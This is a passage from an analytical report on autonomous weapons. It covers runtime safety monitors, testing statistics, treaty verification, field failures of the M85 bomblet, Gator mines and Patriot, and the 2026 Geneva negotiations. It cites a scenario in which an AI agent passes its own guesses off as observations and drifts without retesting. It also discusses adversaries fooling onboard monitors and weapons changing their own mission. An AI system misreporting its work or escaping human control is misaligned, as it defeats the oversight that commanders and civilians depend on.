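The guarantee still depends on the inputs. A false GPS position or an error in the terrain map could defeat the system. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a proof no longer holds when the real vehicle differs significantly from the model.

Researchers have since extended the method. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the backup controller is safe. In their simulations, neural networks flew groups of F-16s without collisions, despite sometimes issuing unsafe commands. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a command would leave a vehicle able to finish its route, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining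 budget. A loitering munition could use the same kind of check to ensure that it never flies too far to return to its permitted area.

### Why there is no equivalent for civilians

Hobbs and colleagues write a safety rule as φ(x) ≥ 0, where x is the measured state of the vehicle and φ is a formula that engineers choose. For Auto GCAS, φ could be the height above the terrain minus a safety margin. Nobody knows how to write φ for "do not attack a civilian" in terms of what instruments measure.

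| What a guarantee needs | "Do not hit the ground" | "Do not attack a civilian" |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable quantity | Height above the terrain | None, because legal status can depend on what people are doing and why |
| A model of how it changes | The physics of flight | None, because a driver can surrender or stop for passengers at any moment |
| Reference data | A terrain map | No map of where civilians are now |
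| A safe fallback | Climb | Hold fire, if there is still time |

An engineer could substitute an estimate, such as φ = 0.01 − P(civilian), where P(civilian) is the software's estimate of the probability that the target is a civilian. A proof could then show that the weapon never fires when this estimate is above 1%. Even if the proof is correct, the weapon could still destroy a civilian bus if the software put the probability at 0.1%.

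Better recognition software would make the estimate more accurate, and testers could measure the improvement. But their evidence would then be statistical, so the 3/n bound would apply again.

The fallback works only if the munition has time to carry it out. A munition that dives at 80 metres per second and needs three seconds to steer clear must decide at least 240 metres from the target. If a bus pulls up after that, the munition cannot steer clear in time, even if its monitor detects the bus perfectly.

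Engineers can still prove useful things about a weapon. They can prove that it won't arm before it receives two separate signals, or that it won't fire after its clock reaches 20 minutes. They can also prove that it won't attack outside a given area, as long as its position reading is correct.

*Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) argues that engineers can make autonomous weapons highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour. That is plausible for a weapon that attacks only warships in a stretch of sea without civilian shipping. But there, people have dealt with most of the problem by choosing the area, and they have to be right that it contains no civilian ships.

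### Opponents and other surprises

Changed weather can make a monitor less reliable, but an enemy will search for its weaknesses. Suppose a monitor fails on one in every 1,000 views of a vehicle. It will do well in random tests, but an enemy who finds such a view, perhaps a certain net draped at a certain angle, can present it every time, raising the failure rate for those vehicles from 0.1% to 100%. Armies can hire people to attack the monitor first, but if they fail to fool it in a month, an opponent with a year and captured examples to practise on may still succeed.

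*The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes a test of this kind for military AI agents that interpret spoken or written orders. A panel of operators writes instructions, including orders to attack and to abort, and records what each one means. The agent receives every instruction in a normal setting and in one that testers have manipulated. The testers score how closely the agent's interpretation matches the intended meaning on a scale from 0 to 1, and an agent that scores below a threshold doesn't enter service. An agent could score well overall despite misunderstanding one abort order in a set of 100 instructions, so abort orders should have their own pass mark.

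More capable software also undermines the assumptions behind ordinary testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them. They argue that AI agents, which pursue a goal through many steps with tools and memory, weaken all eight. They studied software for planning and command, but a munition with an onboard agent would have the same problems.

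One assumption is that testers can sort situations into types and test a sample of each. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent proposes to reassign two units, one doing maintenance and the other protecting the main attack, which begins in an hour. Both proposals belong to the type "move a unit", so a tester who tests only one might pick the harmless one and never discover that the agent would leave the attack exposed.

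Testers also assume that repeated trials are independent. An agent's early mistake affects every later step, so failures tend to cluster. The 3/n bound is then too optimistic, and test results can look more certain than they are.

The most important assumption for a self-monitoring weapon may be that test results stay valid until somebody declares a change. In another scenario, an agent tracks the ships in an area from one watch to the next. It passes on its own guesses along with real observations, without marking which is which. Its behaviour gradually changes, but nobody has installed new software, so nothing triggers a new test.

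Richard and colleagues use the idea of an *assurance case*, which consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. For a munition, the claim might be that the monitor misses fewer than one in 10 targeting mistakes, and the evidence might be 30 mistakes it caught in a desert in June. The weak part is the argument that the monitor will work as well in a town in November. They conclude that present methods can't support broad claims about how an agent will behave. As the methods mature, they could support narrower claims, such as that the agent respects a limit that separate software enforces while the agent runs.

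### Reviewing a weapon that learns

The ICRC wants a new legal review when machine learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. Lundgren and Wood doubt that a weapon that learns during use could ever pass the necessary tests. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that no responsible official could approve an AI agent that changes through learning unless its authority is limited and people can revoke it.

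Repeating the legal review after every change is right in principle but takes a lot of testing. If every update needs 3,000 new tests, a weapon updated every two weeks needs 78,000 a year. An army whose enemy changes its decoys every few days will be tempted to call most updates minor to avoid the review. Leaving the weapon unchanged is also unsafe, because its monitor becomes less reliable as the enemy learns how to fool it.

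Runtime assurance partly solves this problem. The learning component could change freely behind a fixed monitor, and reviewers would repeat their work only when the monitor changed. This suits limits on area and time but doesn't help with recognising civilians, because that is the part that has to learn. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that runtime assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

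Richard and colleagues suggest giving test evidence an expiry date and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. Somebody would then have to keep renewing the decision to field a system. Approval for a munition might lapse after three months, at the first snow, or when the share of aborted attacks doubles. This seems more realistic than a full review of every update, although the person responsible would need the authority to ground the weapon mid-campaign.

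Reviewers also have to decide which changes require a new review. If a commander lowers the confidence threshold from 95% to 90%, the code stays the same, but the weapon will carry out attacks that it blocked during the original review. A change like that deserves a new review more than many software updates do.

People outside the army usually can't tell whether any of this has happened. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, write that no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. They propose requiring a review panel that includes independent experts, with states depositing the findings with the ICRC within 90 days of the weapon being ready. The same rule could cover munitions, though few governments would want to disclose a weapon's weaknesses.

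### American testing policy

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since December of that year, sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems. In operational tests, ordinary troops use a system under realistic conditions. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier tests that guide engineers while they are still building the system. DTE&A, the Pentagon office in charge of developmental testing, says that removing human operators calls for repeated evaluation as a system's abilities grow.

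The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a component may not match how well the whole system performs in operations. Calibration error, discussed earlier, is one such measure. CNAS also recommends broader rules on test safety, because a failed test poses a different risk to human life when the vehicle is uncrewed. If those rules let testers crash more drones, they would help testers collect the thousands of trials needed for the statistics.

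The Pentagon is mostly under pressure to move quickly. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, in which AI agents search intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. It promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", and Richard and colleagues begin their review from that promise. Three months later it announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026), the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology. The Pentagon can buy faster and still run thousands of realistic trials only if much of the testing takes place in simulation, and testers then have to show that the simulator resembles combat.

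### Proof for other states

An army that trusts its own tests still has to convince its rivals. If a treaty limited autonomous weapons, inspectors could count drones and measure their bomb bays, but a permitted weapon might differ from a forbidden one only in its software. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) points out that flipping a software switch could be enough to make a remotely controlled weapon autonomous.

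Armed forces would regard an inspection of their code as far too intrusive. Altmann (2024) adds in *Verification Is Possible* that even if they allowed one, they could upload a different version after the inspectors left. A state could also show inspectors a monitor with a cautious threshold, then lower the threshold before launch. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable".

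Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose checking attacks afterwards. Their treaty would ban fully autonomous weapons, apart from some defensive ones, and allow remotely controlled weapons if a responsible person ordered each attack. The proof would work like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and commander.
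2. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are open for anyone to examine, calculates a *hash* of the record and stores it with the time. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
3. The station sends the stored code to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fires. The command must have the earlier time.
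4. A treaty organisation collects the codes during inspections, while the state keeps the records.
5. Months later, the organisation can ask for the record of a particular attack, calculate its hash again and compare the two.

The scheme is clever because a state commits to one version of events without revealing it. Altmann expects it to cost little because armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. The organisation could investigate attacks chosen at random or suspicious ones, such as those in which a weapon reacted faster than a person could or a swarm split into more groups than its operators could have controlled.

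A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the glass box sealed it, but the record could have been misleading from the start. A state could have an officer press the button for every target that the software picked. The video would show a hand on the controls, and every hash would match. Gubrud and Altmann want the commander to judge each target without relying on machine recognition, but video can't show whether the commander did so. They concede that it is difficult even to prove that a command came from a particular person.

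States could also hide weapons that have no glass box. Gubrud and Altmann reply that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which is hard to conceal. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* proposes combining the sealed records with routine inspections and each state's own intelligence. This answer is good for a large new fleet but weaker for a secret software update to a few hundred existing drones.

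Munitions that destroy themselves pose another difficulty because they also destroy the glass box. Altmann suggests that they send their data to the control station just before impact, but admits that the rules for this and the defences against cheating still need to be worked out. A jammed link would leave no evidence to distinguish an honest state from a dishonest one.

Altmann considers political will the main obstacle. A state under suspicion could refuse to hand over its records. But a treaty can be worth having even without verification. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures, though those weapons probably offer less of an advantage than autonomous ones.

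A more basic problem is that the scheme checks for a human command, so a self-monitoring munition that picks its target while out of contact fails the check however good its monitor is. Engineers could adapt the scheme by sealing a hash of the monitor's software and threshold before launch. Inspectors could later confirm that the weapon carried the version that passed the tests, provided that they trusted the device that calculated the hash. They would still have to take the test results on trust. To persuade them, the state would have to disclose the conditions in which the monitor fails, and an enemy could use that information to defeat it.

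## How self-limiting weapons have behaved in the field

Clearance teams and accident inquiries have recorded how a few older weapons performed in war, so outsiders don't have to take the test results on trust. Mines and bomblets that destroy themselves on a timer have a long record, as does Patriot, an American air-defence system that can classify and engage targets automatically. None of these weapons judges whether an attack is lawful. But the Geneva drafts on autonomous weapons contain a clause on self-termination, and the record of mines and bomblets shows how well self-termination has worked so far.

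### What the treaties require

The CCW already has a numerical standard for self-termination, in *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), its protocol on mines. The standard covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance:

- After 30 days, no more than 10% of activated mines may have failed to self-destruct.
- After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine. Each mine needs a back-up self-deactivation feature to achieve this, such as a battery that runs flat.

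The same limits apply to hand-laid anti-personnel mines outside fenced, marked and guarded areas.

Of 1,000 activated mines, 100 may still be live after a month, and the back-up has to disable 99 of them in the following three months. The back-up relies on the mine's battery running flat, which is sensible because this happens whether or not the self-destruct mechanism works. But the battery drains slowly, and until it is flat, anyone who steps on one of the 100 mines may be killed.

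The limits cover only "activated" mines, so a mine that jams before arming doesn't affect the percentage. They also apply to the mines' design, and the protocol prescribes no test and provides for no inspectors. For scattered anti-tank mines it sets no percentage and requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible". The side that used the mines remains responsible for them whether or not the timer works.

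The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions sets no failure rate. Cluster munitions are shells, rockets or bombs that scatter smaller explosive submunitions, often called bomblets, and the convention bans them with narrow exceptions. *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010), a piece of UK law that reproduces the treaty's wording, exempts a weapon that meets all of these conditions:

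1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The exemption is meant for certain sensor-fuzed weapons, a class that includes the SMArt 155 shell described earlier. A self-destruct mechanism alone does not qualify a weapon for it, and the record of one Israeli bomblet helps explain why.

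### The M85 in Norway and Lebanon

The M85 bomblet weighs 292 grams, and a 155-millimetre artillery shell carries 49 of them. The shell opens several hundred metres above the ground and scatters the bomblets, which should explode on impact. As each bomblet arms in the air, it also lights a slow-burning fuse that serves only as a timer. If the impact doesn't set off the detonator, the fuse should do so 15 seconds after it was lit.

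Several governments and manufacturers cited the M85 bomblet as evidence that self-destruct mechanisms could keep failure rates below 1%. British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed a rate of 0.74%. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compared such claims with sites in southern Lebanon that Israel had shelled in 2006. Clearance teams counted the unexploded bomblets, and the researchers worked out from the empty shell parts how many had landed.

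| Place | Shells | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian test range, 2006 | 192 | 9,408 | 104 | 1.11% |
| East of Aytarun, Lebanon | At most 4 | 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| South-east of Aytarun, Lebanon | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Bafliyah, Lebanon | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The Lebanese figures come from only eight shells, at sites reported because they contained duds. King and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't offer an average for the whole war. The Norwegian foreign ministry also paid for the study while Norway was promoting a treaty. But choosing sites with duds can't explain a gap this large. If bomblets failed independently at the Norwegian rate, fewer than one shell in 50,000 would leave six or more duds.

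Bomblet failures aren't fully independent, because all the bomblets in a shell go through the same firing. A stronger propellant charge makes the shell spin faster, which damages more bomblets. Even so, the failure rate with the strongest charge in the Norwegian test was only 1.47%. The Lebanese figures leave out shells that opened too low or not at all. Including the three such shells at Bafliyah would raise the site's failure rate to 25%.

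The Norwegian test covered 9,408 bomblets but tested only 35 of their back-up self-destruct mechanisms, because the range was hard gravel, on which the impact fuze nearly always worked. The self-destruct mechanism set off 26 of the 9,304 bomblets that exploded and failed on nine others that had armed, a success rate of 74%. The remaining 95 duds had never armed properly, so the mechanism could not work. Without it, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%.

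The monitor on an autonomous weapon is hard to test for the same reason. More impact fuzes fail on soft or overgrown ground, so the back-up matters more there. King and colleagues considered the conditions in Lebanon favourable, with mostly hard ground and well-stored ammunition, so they expected worse results elsewhere.

The M85's impact fuze and its back-up can also fail from a common cause, because both set off the same detonator and both need the same metal slide to move into place first. If a neighbouring bomblet dents the slide's housing on the way out of the shell, neither mechanism will work. About half of the duds that the researchers found in Lebanon from normally opened shells were fully armed, so both mechanisms had failed.

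The M85 failed significantly less often than the older American bomblets used in the same war, which had no self-destruct mechanism. King and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from the mechanism and how much from better manufacturing.

### Duds that were supposed to be safe

Some sources quoted a much lower figure for the M85, a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%. It leaves out duds that had not armed, on the theory that they are harmless. The fuze is designed to stop in a safe state if arming is interrupted.

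Researchers put unarmed duds from the Norwegian trials into concrete mixers to imitate rough handling and transport. Of the M85s, 19.4% exploded, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *"Dangerous dud rate" is misleading*. The tests, which also included a German bomblet, destroyed 32 mixers. A farmer's plough or a child's hands could restart the arming sequence in the same way. In April 2007 a woman in the Lebanese village of Aynata died when she disturbed a buried M85 while gardening, though King and colleagues don't say whether that one had armed.

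The M85's back-up mechanism makes clearance harder. Disposal teams can make some older bomblets safe by pushing the slide back, but the mechanism prevents this once the M85 has armed. It also gives the bomblet a second way to go off.

The M85's failure rates don't carry over to a munition that assesses its targets, because many of the M85's faults came from being fired out of a gun and spun at high speed, which doesn't damage software. The more useful comparison is with what happens after a weapon holds fire. A loitering munition that aborts its attack still has to come down somewhere with its warhead. If it lands in a field with its fuze in an uncertain state, it endangers whoever finds it, even if aborting the attack spared civilians. Its designers therefore need to test the state it ends up in as well as the decision to stop.

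According to Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that helped to produce the M85 study, the findings informed the 2008 treaty negotiations. The agreed exemption limits the number of duds instead of relying on a promised failure rate. An exempt weapon leaves at most nine duds even if every submunition fails. A full load from one type of rocket launcher contains 7,728 bomblets and would leave about 77 duds even at a failure rate of 1%. The limit on numbers is all the more important because, according to King and colleagues, firing enough sensor-fuzed weapons to prove their reliability would be prohibitively expensive.

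The argument has returned since Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it would leave the convention. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* reissues the study and rejects claims that any submunition can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat.

### American mines in Kuwait

American scatterable mines come closer to monitoring themselves, because each one tests its circuits before it arms. About 0.5% fail this test and blow up immediately. The others are set to self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and if that fails, their batteries should be dead within 120 days. US forces used 117,634 of them in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

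The Pentagon said that 99.99% of its self-destructing mines destroy themselves on time, which would have left about 12 duds across the whole war zone. But a company clearing one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported 1,977. A 1998 US Army field manual put the failure rate at 2–5%, which would have left roughly 2,400 to 5,900 duds across the war zone, much closer to what the company found.

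The Department of Defense called the company's data unreliable because the company had reported 746 duds of one artillery-fired anti-tank mine, although US forces had fired only 432. This is a serious objection, since at least 314 of those reports must be wrong if the firing records are right. But most of the mines used in the war were Gators, which aircraft drop. Even if we exclude all artillery-fired mines, the company found 1,046 Gator duds in a single sector, out of 116,770 Gators dropped. That is 0.9%, or about 90 times the rate the department claimed.

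Some of the Gators may also have been misidentified, and the military's records of mine use were incomplete. However, the department offered no count of its own. Its project manager for mines had visited the clearance operation and thought the company's methods and record-keeping were thorough and accurate.

The Pentagon based its claim on tests of almost 67,000 mines over 14 years, none of which was left live. By the 3/n rule, that puts the rate of live mines below about 1 in 22,000, as long as battlefield conditions resemble those of the tests. But Kuwait had extreme heat and blowing sand that buried mines laid on the surface, and field manuals warned that sand made the mines less reliable.

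The two figures also measure different things. A mine that fails to self-destruct may later go dead as its battery runs down, so a dud isn't necessarily a live mine. GAO's evidence therefore casts more doubt on the self-destruct mechanism than on the battery. The clearance teams still treated every dud as dangerous. Some members believed they had seen Gators explode with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, and they suspected that heat was the cause.

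The mine's self-test checks its circuits once, before arming, so it can't detect a fault that develops afterwards. A weapon that tests its camera only at launch would likewise miss a lens that fogged over ten minutes later. The unreliable safeguard also reduced the mines' military value, because higher-than-expected dud rates made some American commanders reluctant to use them where their own troops might have to pass.

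### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base had been running for more than 100 hours and did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to an error in how the computer calculated time.

When Patriot's radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer predicts where a Scud would be next and looks only in a small region around that point, called the range gate. It confirms an object inside the gate as a Scud and filters out everything else.

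The prediction depends on knowing how much time has passed. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, and the computer's 24-bit registers shortened it to 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error was:

360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.3433 seconds

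GAO calculated how far the range gate would move as a result:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, a Scud would be outside the gate.

The rounding error should have been harmless on its own, but a partial software update made it dangerous. The computer scientist Skeel explains in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If the recorded times of both pulses are slightly short, the error almost disappears when the computer subtracts one from the other. To handle fast missiles, programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to Patriot's 20-year-old software, but not everywhere it was needed. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from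 an accurate one, which left the full error of a third of a second.

Patriot had no built-in performance recorder. Portable recorders were available, but American commanders didn't use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did, and on 11 February the Army received their data, which showed that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Patriot loses a target when the shift reaches 50%, which at that rate would take 20 hours. The Army's software office didn't do this calculation because it assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long.

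On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a working clock might not have saved the soldiers.

The system was designed to run for only a few hours at a time, and a test of that length would have shown a shift of a few dozen metres at most. A timer that required a restart every eight hours would have prevented the failure even if nobody understood its cause. This is a good argument for putting simple limits on complicated weapons.

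The case also shows that restraint can be misread. An operator who sees a weapon hold fire may conclude that there is nothing to attack, when the weapon is actually looking in the wrong place. Counting the attacks that a monitor stops will not reveal this fault, so somebody has to check independently what the weapon failed to detect.

### Patriot and friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot failed in the opposite way in the 2003 Iraq war, by shooting down friendly aircraft. On 23 March, local time, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. Another Patriot missile killed the American pilot Nathan White as he flew back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The software had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

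Patriot identified hostile missiles partly by their flight path and partly by whether they answered an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, which prompts an aircraft's transponder to identify it. As the Tornado began its descent, its path matched the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were broad because they covered missiles available worldwide, and the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

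The transponder didn't reply, probably because it had lost power, and Patriot treated the missing reply as evidence of an enemy missile. According to FlightGlobal (2004), the transponder appeared to the crew to be working normally, so they had no warning that they needed another way to identify themselves.

US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed its self-defence rules but found fault with the rules, according to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2004). The Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* also lists firing doctrine, crew training, IFF procedures and "autonomous" operation as contributory factors. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working without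 its usual links to other units, so it had fewer ways to check what its own radar and software indicated.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had been trained to trust the software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

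A low error rate can still be too high when non-targets far outnumber targets. Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which would look excellent in a test report. But of the 11 missiles and aircraft that Patriot engaged in these incidents, two, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. An autonomous munition searching an area with thousands of civilian vehicles and a handful of tanks would face a similar imbalance.

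Patriot did well at its main task. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. A commander under missile attack would therefore have had good reason to keep the system on, despite the danger to friendly aircraft.

Exercises before the war had revealed the problem, unlike the tests of the M85. The board wrote that IFF had performed very poorly and that this was "not exactly a surprise". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), earlier tests in the region had positively identified too few aircraft. A former head of testing at the Pentagon told the magazine that related communications problems had been known since the early 1990s. More testing would have helped little here, because the people who could have fixed the fault already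 had the results.

The Patriot case is the most relevant of these to monitors that assess targets, because Patriot had to classify objects. It also had an advantage that such a monitor would lack on land, since friendly aircraft carry equipment meant to identify them and civilian buses do not. A weapon that treated a missing identification signal as evidence of hostility would rate every bus it detected as more likely to be hostile.

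The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new displays, software and training. It also called for safe corridors through which aircraft could return to base. A corridor protects an aircraft even if its transponder is broken, as long as the battery's crew knows where the corridor is and the pilot stays inside it.

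## What states have agreed and rejected in Geneva

On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a report with an agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The group had also spent years debating how far such a weapon may limit or change itself. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had proposed that a weapon could carry a mechanism to end its own mission but should not be able to change that mission significantly without a human. The restriction on changing the mission was dropped. In November the treaty's members gave the group two more years to write an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

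### Growing support under a rule of consensus

Support for negotiations rose quickly while the group was drafting. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs Into Details* (2025). By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70, including 66 of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Those 66 are just over half of the parties, but a single objection can block a text.

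In March 2026 Pakistan's delegate warned about what this rule could do in the last hours of a session. He recalled a night in 2023 when the group sat until one or two in the morning, asking delegations whether they could live with each passage, and ended up deleting "almost everything" from its report. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records his warning. It is a transcript the organisation made with speech-recognition software, so the wording may contain small errors.

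### A weapon that may stop itself but not rewrite its mission

The GGE on LAWS draft of 18 December 2025 listed measures by which states "should" ensure context-appropriate human judgement and control. Two of them concern self-regulation:

- **Mission parameters:** The weapon must be unable to change these significantly "without human intervention including through real-time machine learning".
- **Deactivation:** People must be able to deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", "and/or" it must have a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanism.

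Treating the two differently makes sense because a weapon that ends its own mission can only reduce the number of attacks, while one that changes its mission may make an attack nobody considered. The clause on mission parameters would have covered the drone described earlier that extends its search into the next valley.

But the clause also covered changes that make a weapon safer. If a munition searching 100 square kilometres cut the area to 25 because its camera had started to blur, the clause would have prohibited that as a significant change made without a human. The chair could have avoided this by restricting only changes that loosen a limit, such as a larger area, a longer search or more types of target. The draft also left "mission parameters" undefined, so it was unclear whether a weapon could lower its own confidence threshold.

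The deactivation clause was weak because it said "and/or". A munition could have met it with either a two-hour timer and no radio, or a radio link that the enemy can jam. Neither feature would protect buses full of evacuees that enter the search area after 80 minutes, when the link has failed. The ICRC's stricter position would require the munition with the radio link to have a self-termination mechanism too.

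### The objections

By 1 September 2026 the clause on mission parameters barred "substantial" changes unless a human made or authorised them. Several military powers objected that afternoon, according to the United Nations transcript.

Israel argued that a system might lawfully update itself within limits people had already set, with no human involved during the operation. It proposed barring only changes made "in a way that would violate IHL". China thought the clause might require constant human control and rule out authorisation given in advance. The United States called the clause problematic "from both a practical and legal perspective". Belgium worried instead that the "human" who approved a change might be someone at the manufacturer, and wanted the approval to come from a person operating the system.

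Israel's point about updates planned in advance was reasonable. A munition told to search the northern half of an area, then the southern half, remains under human control when it moves south. But Israel's replacement would have added little, because using a weapon in violation of the law is already unlawful. It also didn't address how the weapon could determine whether a change was lawful. That would often require judgements about proportionality and civilian status, which are the hardest for software to make.

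The same states wanted a looser deactivation clause. China observed that some small weapons switch off automatically when they lose contact, and suggested that designers include deactivation and self-destruction capabilities "as needed". The United States objected to the word "timely" because the law of war sets no general time limit on how long a weapon may operate. It preferred wording based on the CCW's existing rule on scattered anti-tank mines, so that states would take measures "to the extent feasible" to neutralise or deactivate a weapon once it no longer served its military purpose.

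This makes sense for an abandoned mine but gives little protection during an attack. A munition searching for tanks still serves its military purpose when buses drive into the area, so the American clause would not require it to stop.

Ireland and others worried about the time that might pass between a person's decision and the weapon's effects. To address this, the United States separately proposed feasible measures to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene. The proposal did not specify who or what would do the monitoring, so a government could argue that a monitor on board the weapon was enough.

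### Could a machine "control itself"?

States came closest to addressing whether a machine's restraint counts as human control when they argued about word order. The December draft called for "human judgement and control". By September the chair was proposing "control and human judgment", and Israel, Britain and Japan approved. The change means that "human", which could describe both nouns in the older phrase, now describes only the judgement.

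Pakistan objected that people take control measures just as they make judgements. They set the area, the duration and the kind of target, and they can still switch the weapon off. If the text mentioned only "control", readers could take it to mean that "a machine could control itself". Norway and Belgium also wanted the text to keep it clear that humans exercise control, though Norway would accept the new order if the surrounding paragraphs did so.

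Britain's delegate made the best opposing argument, describing human mechanisms as "only one facet" of the controls needed to obey the law. That is true of any weapon with a safety catch or a timer. Pakistan is concerned that a government might call a much more complicated monitor a control and then stop asking what any person had decided.

The other dispute in this paragraph was over what people must still be able to do after launch. The chair's wording let them exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the expected effects that the attack would be lawful. Ireland also wanted them to remain able to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system".

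Singapore replied that this seemed to demand constant control, which is impossible when a missile is seconds away. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which no person can call off the attack. It argued that with an autonomous weapon, "onboard intelligence and self-control of the system" could abort the attack at any point in the authorised operation.

Finland's remark was unusually direct support for self-monitoring from a government, and it is partly right, because software on board can keep checking after a person has lost contact. But the software too reaches a point after which it cannot abort in time, like the diving munition in an earlier example that needed 240 metres to steer clear of a bus, and it can abort only for reasons it can detect. Finland was arguing against a duty to keep a person able to intervene throughout, and did not claim that the weapon's self-control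 was itself human control.

Norway denied that Ireland's wording required constant supervision. It understood the wording to mean that people must be able to apply a fresh judgement to the weapon when the law requires one. A judgement made before launch might be enough for some attacks, but the duty of constant care requires reassessment when circumstances change. On this view, a commander who may lose contact with a munition could still launch it into an area where nothing is likely to change, but not towards a road that evacuees may soon use.

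The ICRC took a middle position. It agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, but said that people must control its *effects* in each attack. A self-termination mechanism could help them do so. Still, the ICRC insisted that the listed measures were a mandatory minimum, while Israel, Canada and Australia regarded them as tools to use where circumstances required.

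One of those measures had already become weaker. The December draft limited how many engagements a weapon could undertake autonomously, but the September version omitted the limit. Denmark welcomed the deletion, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the limit back. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered it, but argued that a weapon is more likely to stay within its commander's intent if it needs new authorisation after a set number of attacks. Such a limit is also easier to enforce than a rule that depends on recognising civilians, because it needs only a simple counter.

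### The last two days

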